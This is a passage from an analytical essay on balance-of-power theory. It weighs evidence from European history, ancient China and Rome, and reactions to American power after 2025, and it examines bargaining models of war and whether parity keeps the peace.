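| Soft balancing | Obstruction through diplomacy, institutions and law | The obstructing states cooperated with Washington on much else |

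The same event can often support more than one of these theories. Twelve countries joined NATO, the American-led alliance, between 1999 and 2009. Schweller could describe them as bandwagoning, since they allied with the strongest state in the world and hoped to prosper in the West. Walt could say they were balancing against Russia, which was weaker than the United States but much closer. Walt's explanation is more convincing for Estonia, which borders Russia, than for Slovenia.

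China is hard to classify too. Its military spending rose greatly after the early 1990s, as Waltz would expect. But its economy grew so quickly that military spending stayed at roughly 2 percent of national income, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China might have built much the same forces even if the United States had been weaker, because it could afford them.

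Events since 2025 offer a better test of Waltz against Walt, because American intentions seemed to change much faster than American power. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, argues that allies had stayed loyal after 1991 partly out of habit, partly because American protection was a good bargain, and partly because the United States wanted none of their territory. President Trump then threatened to take Greenland from Denmark and declared ambitions towards Canada. Walt acknowledges that several allies first tried flattery and small concessions, but by January 2026 he saw them starting to reduce their dependence on Washington. For example, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had gone to Beijing to announce a new strategic partnership.

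This favours Walt's theory, but only modestly so far, because a trade agreement with China falls far short of a military alliance against the United States. European members of NATO promised in 2025 to spend much more on defence, but Trump had demanded the increase, and it was aimed mainly at Russia. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) called the reaction exactly what international relations theory had predicted, but described new coalitions and alliances only as a possibility.

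### Can anything prove these theories wrong?

Critics suspect that realists can explain any outcome. If states oppose the strongest power, they are balancing. If they join it, they are bandwagoning or balancing against someone nearer. If they do nothing, they are passing the buck, underbalancing or facing a power beyond the threshold. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) argued that realists had rescued their predictions by adding beliefs, domestic politics and varied national goals to their theories, until these were hard to tell apart from rival ones. Two years earlier, John Vasquez had called such research degenerative, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for theories that supporters keep revising after failures without predicting anything new.

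Part of the problem is that the terms are unclear. In *Clarifying the Idea of the Balance of Power*, Poulshock complains that writers have not settled which actions count as balancing or what an equilibrium would look like, and that they often confuse description with advice. Vattel, for example, defined the balance and recommended it within a few pages.

Waltz replied that critics had misunderstood his prediction. Even if states bandwagon more often than they balance, he wrote, that would not refute him, and those who think it would are committing the "numerical fallacy". Ten small states may join the strongest power because they have no choice, while two large ones form the coalition that checks it. This is a fair reply to critics who only count alliances. He was less convincing about timing. He held that a balance will return but that theory "cannot say when", and a prediction without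 a deadline is very hard to refute. A geologist cannot date the next earthquake on a fault either, but if she says the fault slips about once in 150 years, a thousand quiet years would prove her wrong. Waltz gave no such rate. He also attributed the failure of realist predictions about NATO's end to "America's folly", which protected the theory from a result that otherwise counted against it.

Schweller replied to Vasquez that the newer work refined Waltz's proposition without refuting it. The newer theories do sometimes rule out things that the older one allowed. Walt's theory, for instance, implies that a change in perceived intentions can break up an alliance while power stays the same. Daniel Nexon took a middle view in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), which summarizes his review of four books on the subject. He concluded that the evidence rules out the strong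 versions, and that a weak version might be tenable only if it separates the pressures Waltz says states face from his prediction that balances will result. Many other theorists also accept that anarchy makes relative power important, so the weak version is not distinctively a balance-of-power theory.

Some balance-of-power theories predict that states will balance against a rising power and others that they will bandwagon with it, so evidence can refute individual theories but not the whole family. Waltz's theory would be in doubt if rich, capable states left a dominant power unopposed for generations without suffering for it. Japan is a partial case. Waltz thought its reluctance to build nuclear weapons would fade, but a quarter of a century later it still had none. His defenders can reply that American protection has suppressed balancing, a possibility he allowed for, so a state that stayed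 unarmed and safe without a protector would be a stronger test. The strongest evidence against Mearsheimer's theory would be a great power that knowingly declined to dominate its region when it could have done so with acceptable losses. The International Security Podcast describes an article in which Walt argues that this theory, which scholars call offensive realism, exaggerates China's incentive to seek regional dominance.

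Walt's theory would be weakened if allies stayed close to a state they had come to see as dangerous, even though they had other possible allies. Researchers would have to measure their fears separately, for example from private government papers. If the only evidence that a state felt threatened is that it balanced, the theory is true by definition. Similarly, testing Schweller's theory requires identifying the dissatisfied states before they choose sides. Profit would explain little bandwagoning if those states regularly refused to join a winning aggressor, or if most bandwagoners joined out of fear.

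A serious coalition against a state beyond Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold would be the obvious counterexample to their argument, but they would have to say in advance where the threshold is. Their argument would also be much weaker if states often failed to balance against weaker leading states, since the size of the lead would then not explain why they failed to balance. Soft balancing would look like ordinary disagreement if governments obstructed unpopular policies just as readily when weak countries pursued them.

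## Have states in fact united against rising powers?

European great powers have repeatedly formed coalitions against a neighbour whose army threatened to overrun the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. In most of the older state systems that scholars have examined, one state eventually dominated the rest.

### Armies and navies

In a 2005 article, "Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999", the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson used the sizes of the great powers' armies to identify the leading land power in each period, then looked for alliances that other great powers made against it. They found no general tendency for great powers to unite against the leader. Great powers usually did so only once the leader had about a third or more of their combined land forces. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and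 the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise the result as systematic balancing against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders.

This supports a limited version of the balancing claim, in which resistance starts late. The sample is also small, because those five centuries saw only a handful of serious attempts to dominate Europe, such as those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany. Counting alliances shows that states tried to stop a conqueror, but not whether they acted promptly or persistently. Of the great powers, only Britain never allied with Napoleon. Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, and the coalition that finally beat him formed after he had lost most of that army. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that European states had often hidden from such dangers or joined the stronger side.

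Levy and Thompson (2010) turned to the leading naval powers in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*. These were successively Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Coalitions against them were much rarer. The more naval power the leader had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy a country and replace its government. A sea power usually has a small army and wants markets more than its rivals' land. It may even be useful to other great powers, by keeping trade routes open or helping them against a land power next door. They cite the writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only the first threatened people's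 freedom. (Many of Britain's colonial subjects would have disagreed, but the theory is about great powers.)

The pattern has exceptions. England and France attacked the Dutch together in 1672, and France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain during the American War of Independence.

In an exchange published in *International Security* in 2011, David Blagden questioned whether sea power was the real cause. Britain and the United States have water between them and their main rivals, which makes them less threatening whatever kind of forces they have. He also objected that Levy and Thompson had left out internal balancing. Before 1914, for example, Germany built a battle fleet aimed at Britain, which would not appear in a count of alliances.

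Levy and Thompson stood by their distinction between land and sea powers. They had concentrated on alliances partly because states arm for many reasons, and it is often hard to tell against whom. This is a fair defence of their method, but it limits their conclusion to coalitions. It is also hard to separate the effect of sea power from that of geography. Portugal and the Netherlands had land borders, which helps a little, but the leading sea powers for most of the last three centuries have been Britain and the United States, both separated by water from the other great powers. Five hundred years of data therefore provide little evidence of how states would treat a sea power next door.

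### Systems of states outside modern Europe

Europe may also be unusual. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) brings together eight case studies from other places and periods, covering more than 2,000 years and seven systems (two of the studies are about Rome). The full studies are in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

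| System | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | A Greek alliance defeated the Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BCE and after | Rome dominated |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha conquered most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered every rival |
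| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain then conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China was dominant for most of the period |

Only the Greeks clearly stopped the strongest power before it dominated them. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict any theory that systems of states tend towards balance. Six out of seven is probably higher than the typical rate of failure, since several of these places are famous because of their empires. But in a wider survey of about 7,500 years, the same scholars found balanced and unbalanced systems roughly equally common, which still counts against the view that balance is the normal condition.

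Kaufman and colleagues count only efforts to check a state that might dominate the whole system as balancing. Under this definition, a king who joined Assyria because he feared a nearer enemy was bandwagoning, though Walt might say he was balancing against a threat. The strict definition reduces the amount of balancing they find, but it does not affect who won.

They suggest several reasons why balancing fails. States rely on others to resist the rising power, and it may not be obvious which of several ambitious powers is the real danger. Defeating one may also help the next. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BCE, and by 539 the Persians had conquered both and ruled a larger empire than Assyria's. Rulers who try to strengthen their states also meet resistance at home from people who would lose from the reforms. Finally, some conquerors are good at governing what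 they take. If each conquest brings in more taxes and soldiers than it takes to hold, the next one is easier.

In a 2009 reply in the same journal, "The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?", Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni denied that the study had refuted the theory. The dispute was largely about what the theory predicts and where it applies. States may balance often and still lose, and a system such as East Asia, where China's neighbours had long accepted its seniority, may be too hierarchical to test a theory about anarchy.

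Wohlforth and colleagues defended their conclusions in the same issue. They have a good answer to the second point, because realists themselves had claimed that the theory holds everywhere. Kaufman and colleagues quote Waltz's statement that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Excluding every system that became a hierarchy would also exclude the cases that could prove the theory wrong. The first point is stronger, but it supports only the modest claim that threatened states often try to resist. A weak state deciding whether to rely on a coalition also needs to know how often coalitions win.

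### How Qin conquered its rivals

Ancient China is the hardest case for the balancing claim because it once closely resembled Europe. Pines, in *Serving All-under-Heaven*, describes large territorial states in the Warring States period (453 to 221 BCE) that consolidated internally and grew apart from one another, as European states later did. Hui (2005), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, finds frequent wars, alliances and growing bureaucracies in both places, but in China one state conquered all the others, while Europe maintained a balance of power.

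Seven major states competed, and Qin, in the far west, did not start out as the strongest. Wei was the early leader, and balancing could evidently work against it. When Wei attacked Zhao in the 350s BCE, and then Han about a decade later, Qi came to the victim's aid each time and beat Wei badly.

Qin was meanwhile reorganising itself. From 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang registered households, sent appointed officials to govern counties and rewarded soldiers with rank and land for the enemy heads they took. Other states could learn of these reforms, and Shang Yang had come to Qin from Wei. But such reforms took power from nobles, who fought back. In Chu, they killed the reformer Wu Qi in 381 BCE as soon as the king who protected him died. Shang Yang also lost his royal protector and died violently in 338, but Qin kept his system.

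The other states called uniting against Qin *hezong* and siding with it *lianheng*. Five of them attacked Qin in 318 BCE, but only three did much fighting, and Qin defeated them the following year. A few years later Qin tried to separate Chu from Qi. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's envoy Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land if he broke with Qi, then said he had offered six once the king had done so.

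In 296 BCE Qi, Han and Wei forced their way through Qin's main defensive pass and made it return some territory. Qi then annexed the smaller state of Song, which alarmed the other states. In 284 Qin joined Yan and three other states to crush Qi, and Yan's army occupied most of the country for about five years. The coalition stopped a state that was growing too strong, but in doing so it ruined one of the two eastern powers most capable of holding Qin back.

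Qin crushed Zhao's army at Changping in 260 BCE. Qin's agents reportedly spread a rumour that Qin really feared a young general with little experience, and the king of Zhao put him in command. Zhao also asked Qi for grain, but Qi refused. The remaining states could still act together after this defeat. Wei and Chu saved Zhao's capital in 257, and in 247 a prince of Wei led troops from five states to victory over Qin. Qin then paid people in Wei to say that the prince wanted the throne, and the king dismissed him.

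After a final coalition against it failed in 241 BCE, Qin conquered its six rivals one at a time between 230 and 221. Qi, the last to fall, surrendered with hardly a fight. Its chief minister had been taking Qin's money and had advised the king to stay out of the others' wars.

Sima Qian wrote more than a century later and liked a good story, so he may have embellished some of these bribes and tricks. The sequence of coalitions and conquests is more certain. Hui attributes Qin's success to its reforms and its ruthless strategy of dividing its enemies. European rulers who sought to dominate the continent more often borrowed to pay for war, hired mercenaries and sold offices, which weakened their states over time. If Hui is right, the balance of power in Europe owed a good deal to the weaknesses of would-be conquerors, and their neighbours' vigilance mattered less than is usually thought.

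Ideas may have mattered too. By the eighteenth century many Europeans thought a balance of power was good, while most Chinese thinkers of the Warring States period wanted a single ruler to end the wars. Chinese ministers also moved freely between courts, and several who made Qin strong came from states it later conquered.

Rome's rise shows a different way for balancing to go wrong. Around 201 BCE, Philip V of Macedon was attacking cities in the Aegean, and Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help. They were sensibly balancing against the nearer danger, but they brought in a stronger power from further away. Rome defeated Philip and, in 168, abolished the Macedonian monarchy. Rhodes had annoyed the Romans by trying to mediate in the war that led to this, so Rome opened a duty-free port at Delos, and Rhodian envoys complained that their harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas to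 150,000. Rhodes could no longer turn to Macedon for help against Rome. Rome was also unusually good at using what it conquered, because its Italian allies owed it soldiers and its army could grow as it added allies.

### Reactions to American power

Levy and Thompson were not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after 1991, because it was the leading sea power. The states that worked hardest against it, such as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, had more reason to fear it. Even they did not form a common alliance. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024, but China and Russia did not promise to fight for each other when they declared a friendship with "no limits" in 2022.

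President Trump's second term, which began in 2025, was a harder test because he threatened allies as well as rivals. Most allies gave way at first. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, notes that the European Union accepted a lopsided trade deal in July 2025, hoping Trump would keep supporting Ukraine, while Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs. Walt adds that Trump preferred to deal with countries one at a time because it gave him more leverage.

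Trump treated China differently, suspending his trade war with it and shelving planned sanctions against its Ministry of State Security. China controls most of the world's refined rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need. Walt concludes that Trump could not bully other great powers as he had weaker states. This fits rather well with the claim that only countervailing force restrains a dominant actor, and the force here was commercial.

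Some countries also began looking for alternatives to the United States. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended a summit in Tianjin, China, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Vietnam expanded its military ties with Russia. Canada set a target of doubling its non-U.S. exports within a decade.

In his speech at Davos on 20 January 2026, Carney tried to turn such separate moves into a common policy. He argued that when middle powers negotiate alone with a hegemon, "We compete with each other to be the most accommodating." Qin exploited much the same problem. Carney proposed different coalitions for different issues: buyers' clubs for critical minerals, a trade link between the European Union and the Trans-Pacific Partnership that would cover 1.5 billion people, and cooperation on AI so that democracies need not choose between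 "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies with the largest data centres. Canada had signed twelve other trade and security deals in six months, joined a European arms-procurement scheme and planned to double its defence spending by 2030.

Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called Carney's speech by far the best account any Western head of government had given of how middle powers could cope. But Carney also called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual defence clause "unwavering", and the United States is NATO's strongest member. He wanted to reduce American leverage over Canada while staying allied with the United States. This policy hedges against a dominant state and could later become balancing, but it is not yet a coalition to stop that state.

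Walt, whose theory predicts that states balance against threats, does not expect "a vast countervailing coalition" against the United States, which he thinks is too strong and too well placed. He expects it to lose influence gradually as other states reduce their dependence on it. A Cato Institute reply to Brooks and Wohlforth argues that the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and that China already constrains what Washington can do. That argument is reasonable when the question is whether the United States is still the only superpower, but the intensity of balancing matters a great deal to a country wondering whether anyone will defend it.

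China may soon provide a better test of these theories than the United States has. By May 2026, Walt had come to see Chinese dominance as a real possibility (*Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, 2026). China borders fourteen countries by land and has a large army, so Levy and Thompson's theory implies it should meet more resistance than the United States did. If it does not, threats to territory matter less than Levy and Thompson think.

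### When do states unite?

The best-supported explanation for why states unite against a strong power is that it threatens their territory. This fits the contrast between leading land and sea powers over five centuries. It also fits the timing in 2026, when allies that had put up with tariffs became more defiant over Greenland, though this evidence is weak because many other things had changed by then.

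Proximity is hard to separate from threats to territory, as Blagden's criticism implies, because the states most able to seize land are usually neighbours. Together they probably make balancing more likely, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. They don't guarantee it, since Han and Wei bordered Qin and repeatedly lost land to it, yet both sometimes fought on its side because they were too exposed to refuse.

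Time seems to be necessary for a coalition but far from sufficient, though the evidence comes mostly from comparing a few cases. Napoleon's enemies needed several attempts, and they could learn from the early ones because he never eliminated all of his opponents. A faster or more complete victory would have denied them that chance. But China's states had well over a century between Shang Yang's first reforms and Qin's final conquests, and many of them spent it fighting each other.

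The ability to coordinate probably explains more of the difference between success and failure. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, some important cities, including Thebes, fought for Persia, and the victors' monument at Delphi listed only 31 of the many hundreds of Greek cities. The 31 won partly because they agreed on a leader. Athens accepted a Spartan commander even though it supplied the most ships. Britain later paid its allies to keep armies in the field against Napoleon. This evidence is vulnerable to hindsight, because historians can always say that a defeated coalition coordinated badly. A fair test would have to measure coordination before the outcome was known, and studies of older systems mostly lack the records for that.

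Help from outside may matter as much as any of these. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought that Europe stayed balanced because new powers from its edges, notably Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest. The states that Qin conquered had no comparable outside powers to help them, and a state that came to dominate the whole world would face none.

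## Is rough parity more peaceful than dominance?

Theorists disagree sharply about the peace claim, which holds that rough parity makes war less likely than dominance does. This claim could be false even if the balancing claim is true, because coalitions that stop a conqueror usually have to fight a war to do it, as Napoleon's enemies did.

### Two opposed predictions

Balance-of-power writers expect parity to deter attack because a state that attacks an equal may well lose. In Quinn and Wilkenfeld's summary of this view, uncertainty about the outcome makes both sides cautious. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) quotes Arnold Wolfers, who thought that a balance restraining every nation would eventually keep the peace better than dominance by any state, however peaceful that state seemed. Quincy Wright thought a world of only two states would be very unstable unless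 they were nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics*, first published in 1958, that dominance is more peaceful than parity. He wrote that if the gap is large, "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. He and Jacek Kugler developed the argument in *The War Ledger* (1980) as *power transition theory*. They pictured the world as a hierarchy in which the dominant state has set most of the rules and the states that benefit from them support it. In their account, the danger comes when a large, dissatisfied state industrialises and catches up, because it then has both a grievance and a chance of winning. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (Wohlforth, 2014) describes Robert Gilpin's version, which adds that leading states tend to lose their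 lead over time, so rising states gain more and more by challenging the order.

### What the statistics show

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975, using national income to measure power. For each period of about two decades, they checked whether each pair of leading states was roughly equal, whether one was overtaking the other, and whether they fought.

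| The pair's relative power | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

These figures are weaker evidence against parity than they might seem, because equal pairs fought only when one state was overtaking the other, and then only half the time. If overtaking made no difference, the chance of all five wars falling in the bottom row would be about one in sixty. That overstates the evidence that overtaking matters, since a single world war could be counted for more than one pair of states.

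Later studies used many more cases. Bremer (1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war more likely between those of similar power. But when several conditions were analysed together, the absence of overwhelming preponderance ranked only fifth among the six that made war more likely. A shared border ranked first and the lack of an alliance second. Overwhelming preponderance meant an advantage of about ten to one, so the result is little help in judging whether a neighbour of equal size is safer than one twice as large. In a typical year only about one pair of states in 14,000 goes to war, so a condition that doubled the risk would raise it to one in 7,000, although neighbours and great powers face far more risk than the average pair.

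Counting allies could change the result, since a state that is weak alone may be strong with allies. Kim (1992) included the challenger's allies in a study of great powers from 1648 to 1815 and still found that rough equality between the two sides made war more likely. Other results conflict with this. Powell reports that Siverson and Tennefoss found parity safer, and that Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found it safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very evenly or very unevenly distributed, which would make a moderate lead the most dangerous arrangement.

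There is good reason to doubt that parity itself makes war much more or less likely. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that most studies do not account properly for countries' size. Larger, more powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight, and size and distance predict conflict better than anything else in studies of pairs of countries. Malta and Iceland are roughly equal in power, as France and Germany were in 1914, but only France and Germany were ever likely to go to war.

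Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, offers a different explanation for the link between parity and conflict. States tend to become independent in regional clusters and develop in similar conditions, so neighbours often start out about equal and stay that way. For example, two poor colonies that gain independence in the same decade may be equal in power and fight over an unsettled border they inherited. A researcher could then mistake their equality for the cause of the fighting. In data from 1816 to 2001, the link between parity and armed disputes disappeared when Gibler controlled for the conditions in which states were founded, and he found no link between parity and war.

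Daniel Geller and Konstantinos Travlos studied the whole system of states instead of pairs, treating each of the 192 years from 1816 to 2007 as one observation. Their main result, reported in Travlos (2020), *Publication Summary*, is that a combination of unequal power and cooperation among the major powers was most conducive to peace. When the model included all their measures, years in which power was more concentrated had fewer and less deadly wars, and so did years in which the major powers cooperated more closely. They counted shared membership in security institutions and broad alliances as signs of more cooperation, and alliances or linked rivalries aimed at other major powers as signs of less. Cooperation scored highest in the years just after Napoleon's defeat and lowest in the early Cold War.

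However, the study gives only mixed support to the idea that dominance by a single state keeps the peace. A larger share of power for the leading state went with fewer wars when Geller and Travlos considered it alone, but with deadlier wars when they included their other variables. The 192 years also amount to far fewer than 192 independent tests, because the distribution of power hardly changes from one year to the next. Major powers find it easier to cooperate when they are not about to fight each other, so some of the cooperation may be a result of peace rather than its cause.

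### Do power transitions cause wars?

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject most of power transition theory. They find that no state has been able to arrange the European or international system to suit itself for long at the other major powers' expense. They also find that power transitions have been very rare and mostly peaceful, and have resulted from wars more often than they have caused them. The first finding may be the most damaging, because the theory needs a dominant state whose order others want to overthrow.

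Other studies arrive at very different counts. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Lynch and Hoffman's *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (2020) surveys several recent studies and concludes that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 involved direct fighting between great powers.

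Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Allison includes failed challenges, whereas a completed transition requires one state to pass another. Organski expected a challenger's rise to lead to war, but a war can also cause a transition. If a war ruins the leading state and leaves another on top, Lynch and Hoffman can count a violent transition, and Lebow and Valentino can say that the war caused it. Lebow and Valentino's reading gives no reason to fear that a state will start a war because it is catching up.

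In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow also doubts that the competing theories identify the right motive for war. His data on wars since 1648 suggest that rising, great and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. Motives are hard to classify, since a government may want a province for all three reasons, but the finding is still a problem for both sides of the debate.

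### When power and benefits do not match

Powell suggests a reason for the contradictory statistics. When a state becomes stronger, its rival is more willing to accept any given demand, but the stronger state also demands more. Organski emphasised the first effect and Wolfers the second, and it is not obvious which will be larger.

Powell's model has two states bargaining over territory, neither of which knows how costly the other would find a war. Let *p* be the first state's chance of winning a war and *q* the share of the territory it already holds. In his simplest case, the probability of war is

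|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as the gap between *p* and *q* is no more than one half. Beyond that it stays at one quarter. If two equally strong states each hold half the territory, the probability is zero. If they are equally strong but one holds 70 percent, it is 0.2 − 0.04, or 16 percent. If the state with 70 percent of the territory also has a 70 percent chance of winning, the probability is zero again, although the two are far from equal.

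The 16 percent figure depends on a particular assumption about the costs of war. The main result, that war is least likely when each state's share matches its power, holds without that assumption as long as the states don't like taking risks. Melos had a severe mismatch, since it held all of its own island but had almost no chance of defending it. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), who model conflict in general, also conclude that a key cause of war is a mismatch between a side's military power and its political power, which determines what it gets without fighting.

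Most statistical studies leave out *q*, partly because nobody has a good measure of how satisfied a state is with what it has. They therefore group equally powerful states that share benefits evenly with equally powerful states that don't. The model also suggests a problem with the parity proposal, since building up a weak state without giving it a larger share of the benefits could create a mismatch between power and benefits where there was none.

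### Why a declining state may attack now

War is puzzling because it destroys things the two sides could have shared, a problem James Fearon set out in an influential 1995 article. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. At even odds, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. If one state has a 90 percent chance of winning, the two expect 72 and 8, and both would prefer a split of 80 to 20. The balance of power affects the terms of the deal, but both sides always prefer some deal to war.

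The two states may nevertheless be unable to trust each other to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that fighting breaks out if

*d* × *M*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. *B* is the total value today of everything they will ever have to divide. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each expects to get by fighting, and *d* is again the weight they give to next year. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting.

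Suppose the two states divide benefits worth 1 every year and *d* is 0.9, so *B* is 10. A war would destroy a fifth of this, leaving 8 for the winner and nothing for the loser. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning now but will have a 70 percent chance from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of 8, or 5.6. If it waits, it can get at most all of this year's 1. From next year, the rising state can secure 5.6 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves 4.4 of the 10 for the declining state. That 4.4 is worth 3.96 today, so waiting brings at most 4.96, and the declining state does better by attacking. In the inequality, the left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2.

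Both states would prefer a permanent split that gave the declining state 65 percent of the benefits. The declining state would get 6.5 instead of 5.6, and the rising state 3.5 instead of 2.4. But a year later the rising state could get 5.6 by fighting and would demand a new deal, so it cannot commit now to keeping this split.

The declining state would have no reason to attack if the same total shift in power happened slowly. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes up by 10 percentage points a year for four years. The declining state could then take everything for four years before settling for less, and waiting would be worth up to 6.3. With the other numbers unchanged, a sudden jump in the rising state's chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent also leads to war, as does one from 50 to 90, so the point at which the two states become equal has no special importance.

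This could explain why Organski and Kugler found wars among equal pairs only when one state was overtaking the other. But in power transition theory the challenger usually starts the war, while in this version of Powell's model the state about to lose relative power does. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that such models predict a rising state will wait until it is stronger, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

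Powell himself raises another doubt in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. He notes that the shift in power has to be larger than everything the two sides would save by avoiding war, which may seem implausible. States can also respond to an unfavourable change by spending more on arms. A shift of forty percentage points in a year is much faster than ordinary economic growth would produce. A new weapon might cause one that fast, which is why some writers worry about preventive attacks on AI projects.

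Parity does little to prevent war if each side is better off striking first. Suppose two equal states each have a 65 percent chance of winning if they attack first and a 35 percent chance if the other does. If war destroys a fifth of the value of what they are fighting over, each expects 52 percent of the original value from striking first, and no peaceful split can give both that much.

Parity can also be expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States did not start a war, and both countries spent heavily on deterrence for decades.

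### How would anyone know that two states are equal?

Many statistical studies measure power with an index that averages a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. On this index, China passed the United States in the 1990s, when the American economy was still several times larger. A study using national income would have classed the two countries as very unequal.

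Location makes parity harder to measure. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) finds that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to armed disputes, and argues that their mistake is to ignore that power weakens with distance. Two states with equal forces may be very unequal where they would fight. *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (Moul, 2003) criticizes researchers for reducing both theories to a comparison of two states' capabilities and neglecting geography, alliances and the effect of nuclear weapons.

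Governments have to make similar estimates, and their errors matter most near parity. Suppose two states have identical forces, and *m* is 3 in the formula Hirshleifer used for the odds of winning. If each state overestimates its relative strength by 20 percent, each thinks it has a 63 percent chance of winning. Even if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects to get slightly more than half of the original total by fighting, so no split satisfies both. When one state's forces are ten times the other's, the same error changes almost nothing, because both sides still know who would win.

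Some governments act cautiously because they know they might be wrong, as balance-of-power writers can point out, but overconfidence is hard to correct because rivals have reasons to exaggerate their strength and hide their weaknesses. Better information does not always bring peace either. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, because it concluded that it could not accept them.

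### Peace and freedom from domination

When a threat succeeds without fighting, war statistics count the result as peace. If Melos had submitted to Athens, there would have been no war to count. The Correlates of War project, which supplies much of the data for these studies, counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The project lists a war for Hungary in 1956, when Hungarians fought the Soviet army, but none for Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the army did not resist the Soviet-led invasion. Czechoslovakia still lost its political reforms, and Soviet troops stayed for more than twenty years. Geller and Travlos count only wars between states, which excludes many wars of colonial conquest.

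Avoiding war and avoiding domination are therefore different goals, and parity may serve one better than the other. The philosopher Philip Pettit regards people as dominated if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person chooses not to. A slave with a kind master is still dominated. A state under a mild hegemon is in a similar position because the hegemon can change the terms later.

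In Organski's argument for preponderance, peace holds because the stronger side gets what it wants. In Fearon's bargaining problem, both equal and unequal pairs of states can avoid war, but on very different terms. If war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100, a state with an even chance of winning can hold out for 40, while a state with a 10 percent chance can hold out for only 8. Anything more depends on bargaining position or the stronger state's goodwill. The case for parity is therefore stronger if the aim is to prevent domination than if it is to prevent war. Whether preventing domination is worth some extra risk of war depends heavily on how destructive the war would be and how badly the hegemon would behave.

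Parity among the strongest states may not protect weaker ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none of them would gain an advantage over the others. They preserved a rough balance, but Poland ceased to exist as an independent state for more than a century.

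## Have dominant states ever restrained themselves?

When nobody can stop a dominant state, weaker states have to hope that it will restrain itself. The strong restraint claim implies that it never will. There are several possible counterexamples, but a less obvious force might explain the restraint in each case.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In Powell's model, a state about to lose a large advantage may do best to attack at once, and many people drew that conclusion. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. According to Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, the philosopher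 Bertrand Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945, then for a time denied having done so. Commentators usually say he wanted to force the Soviets into a world government before both sides had the bomb.

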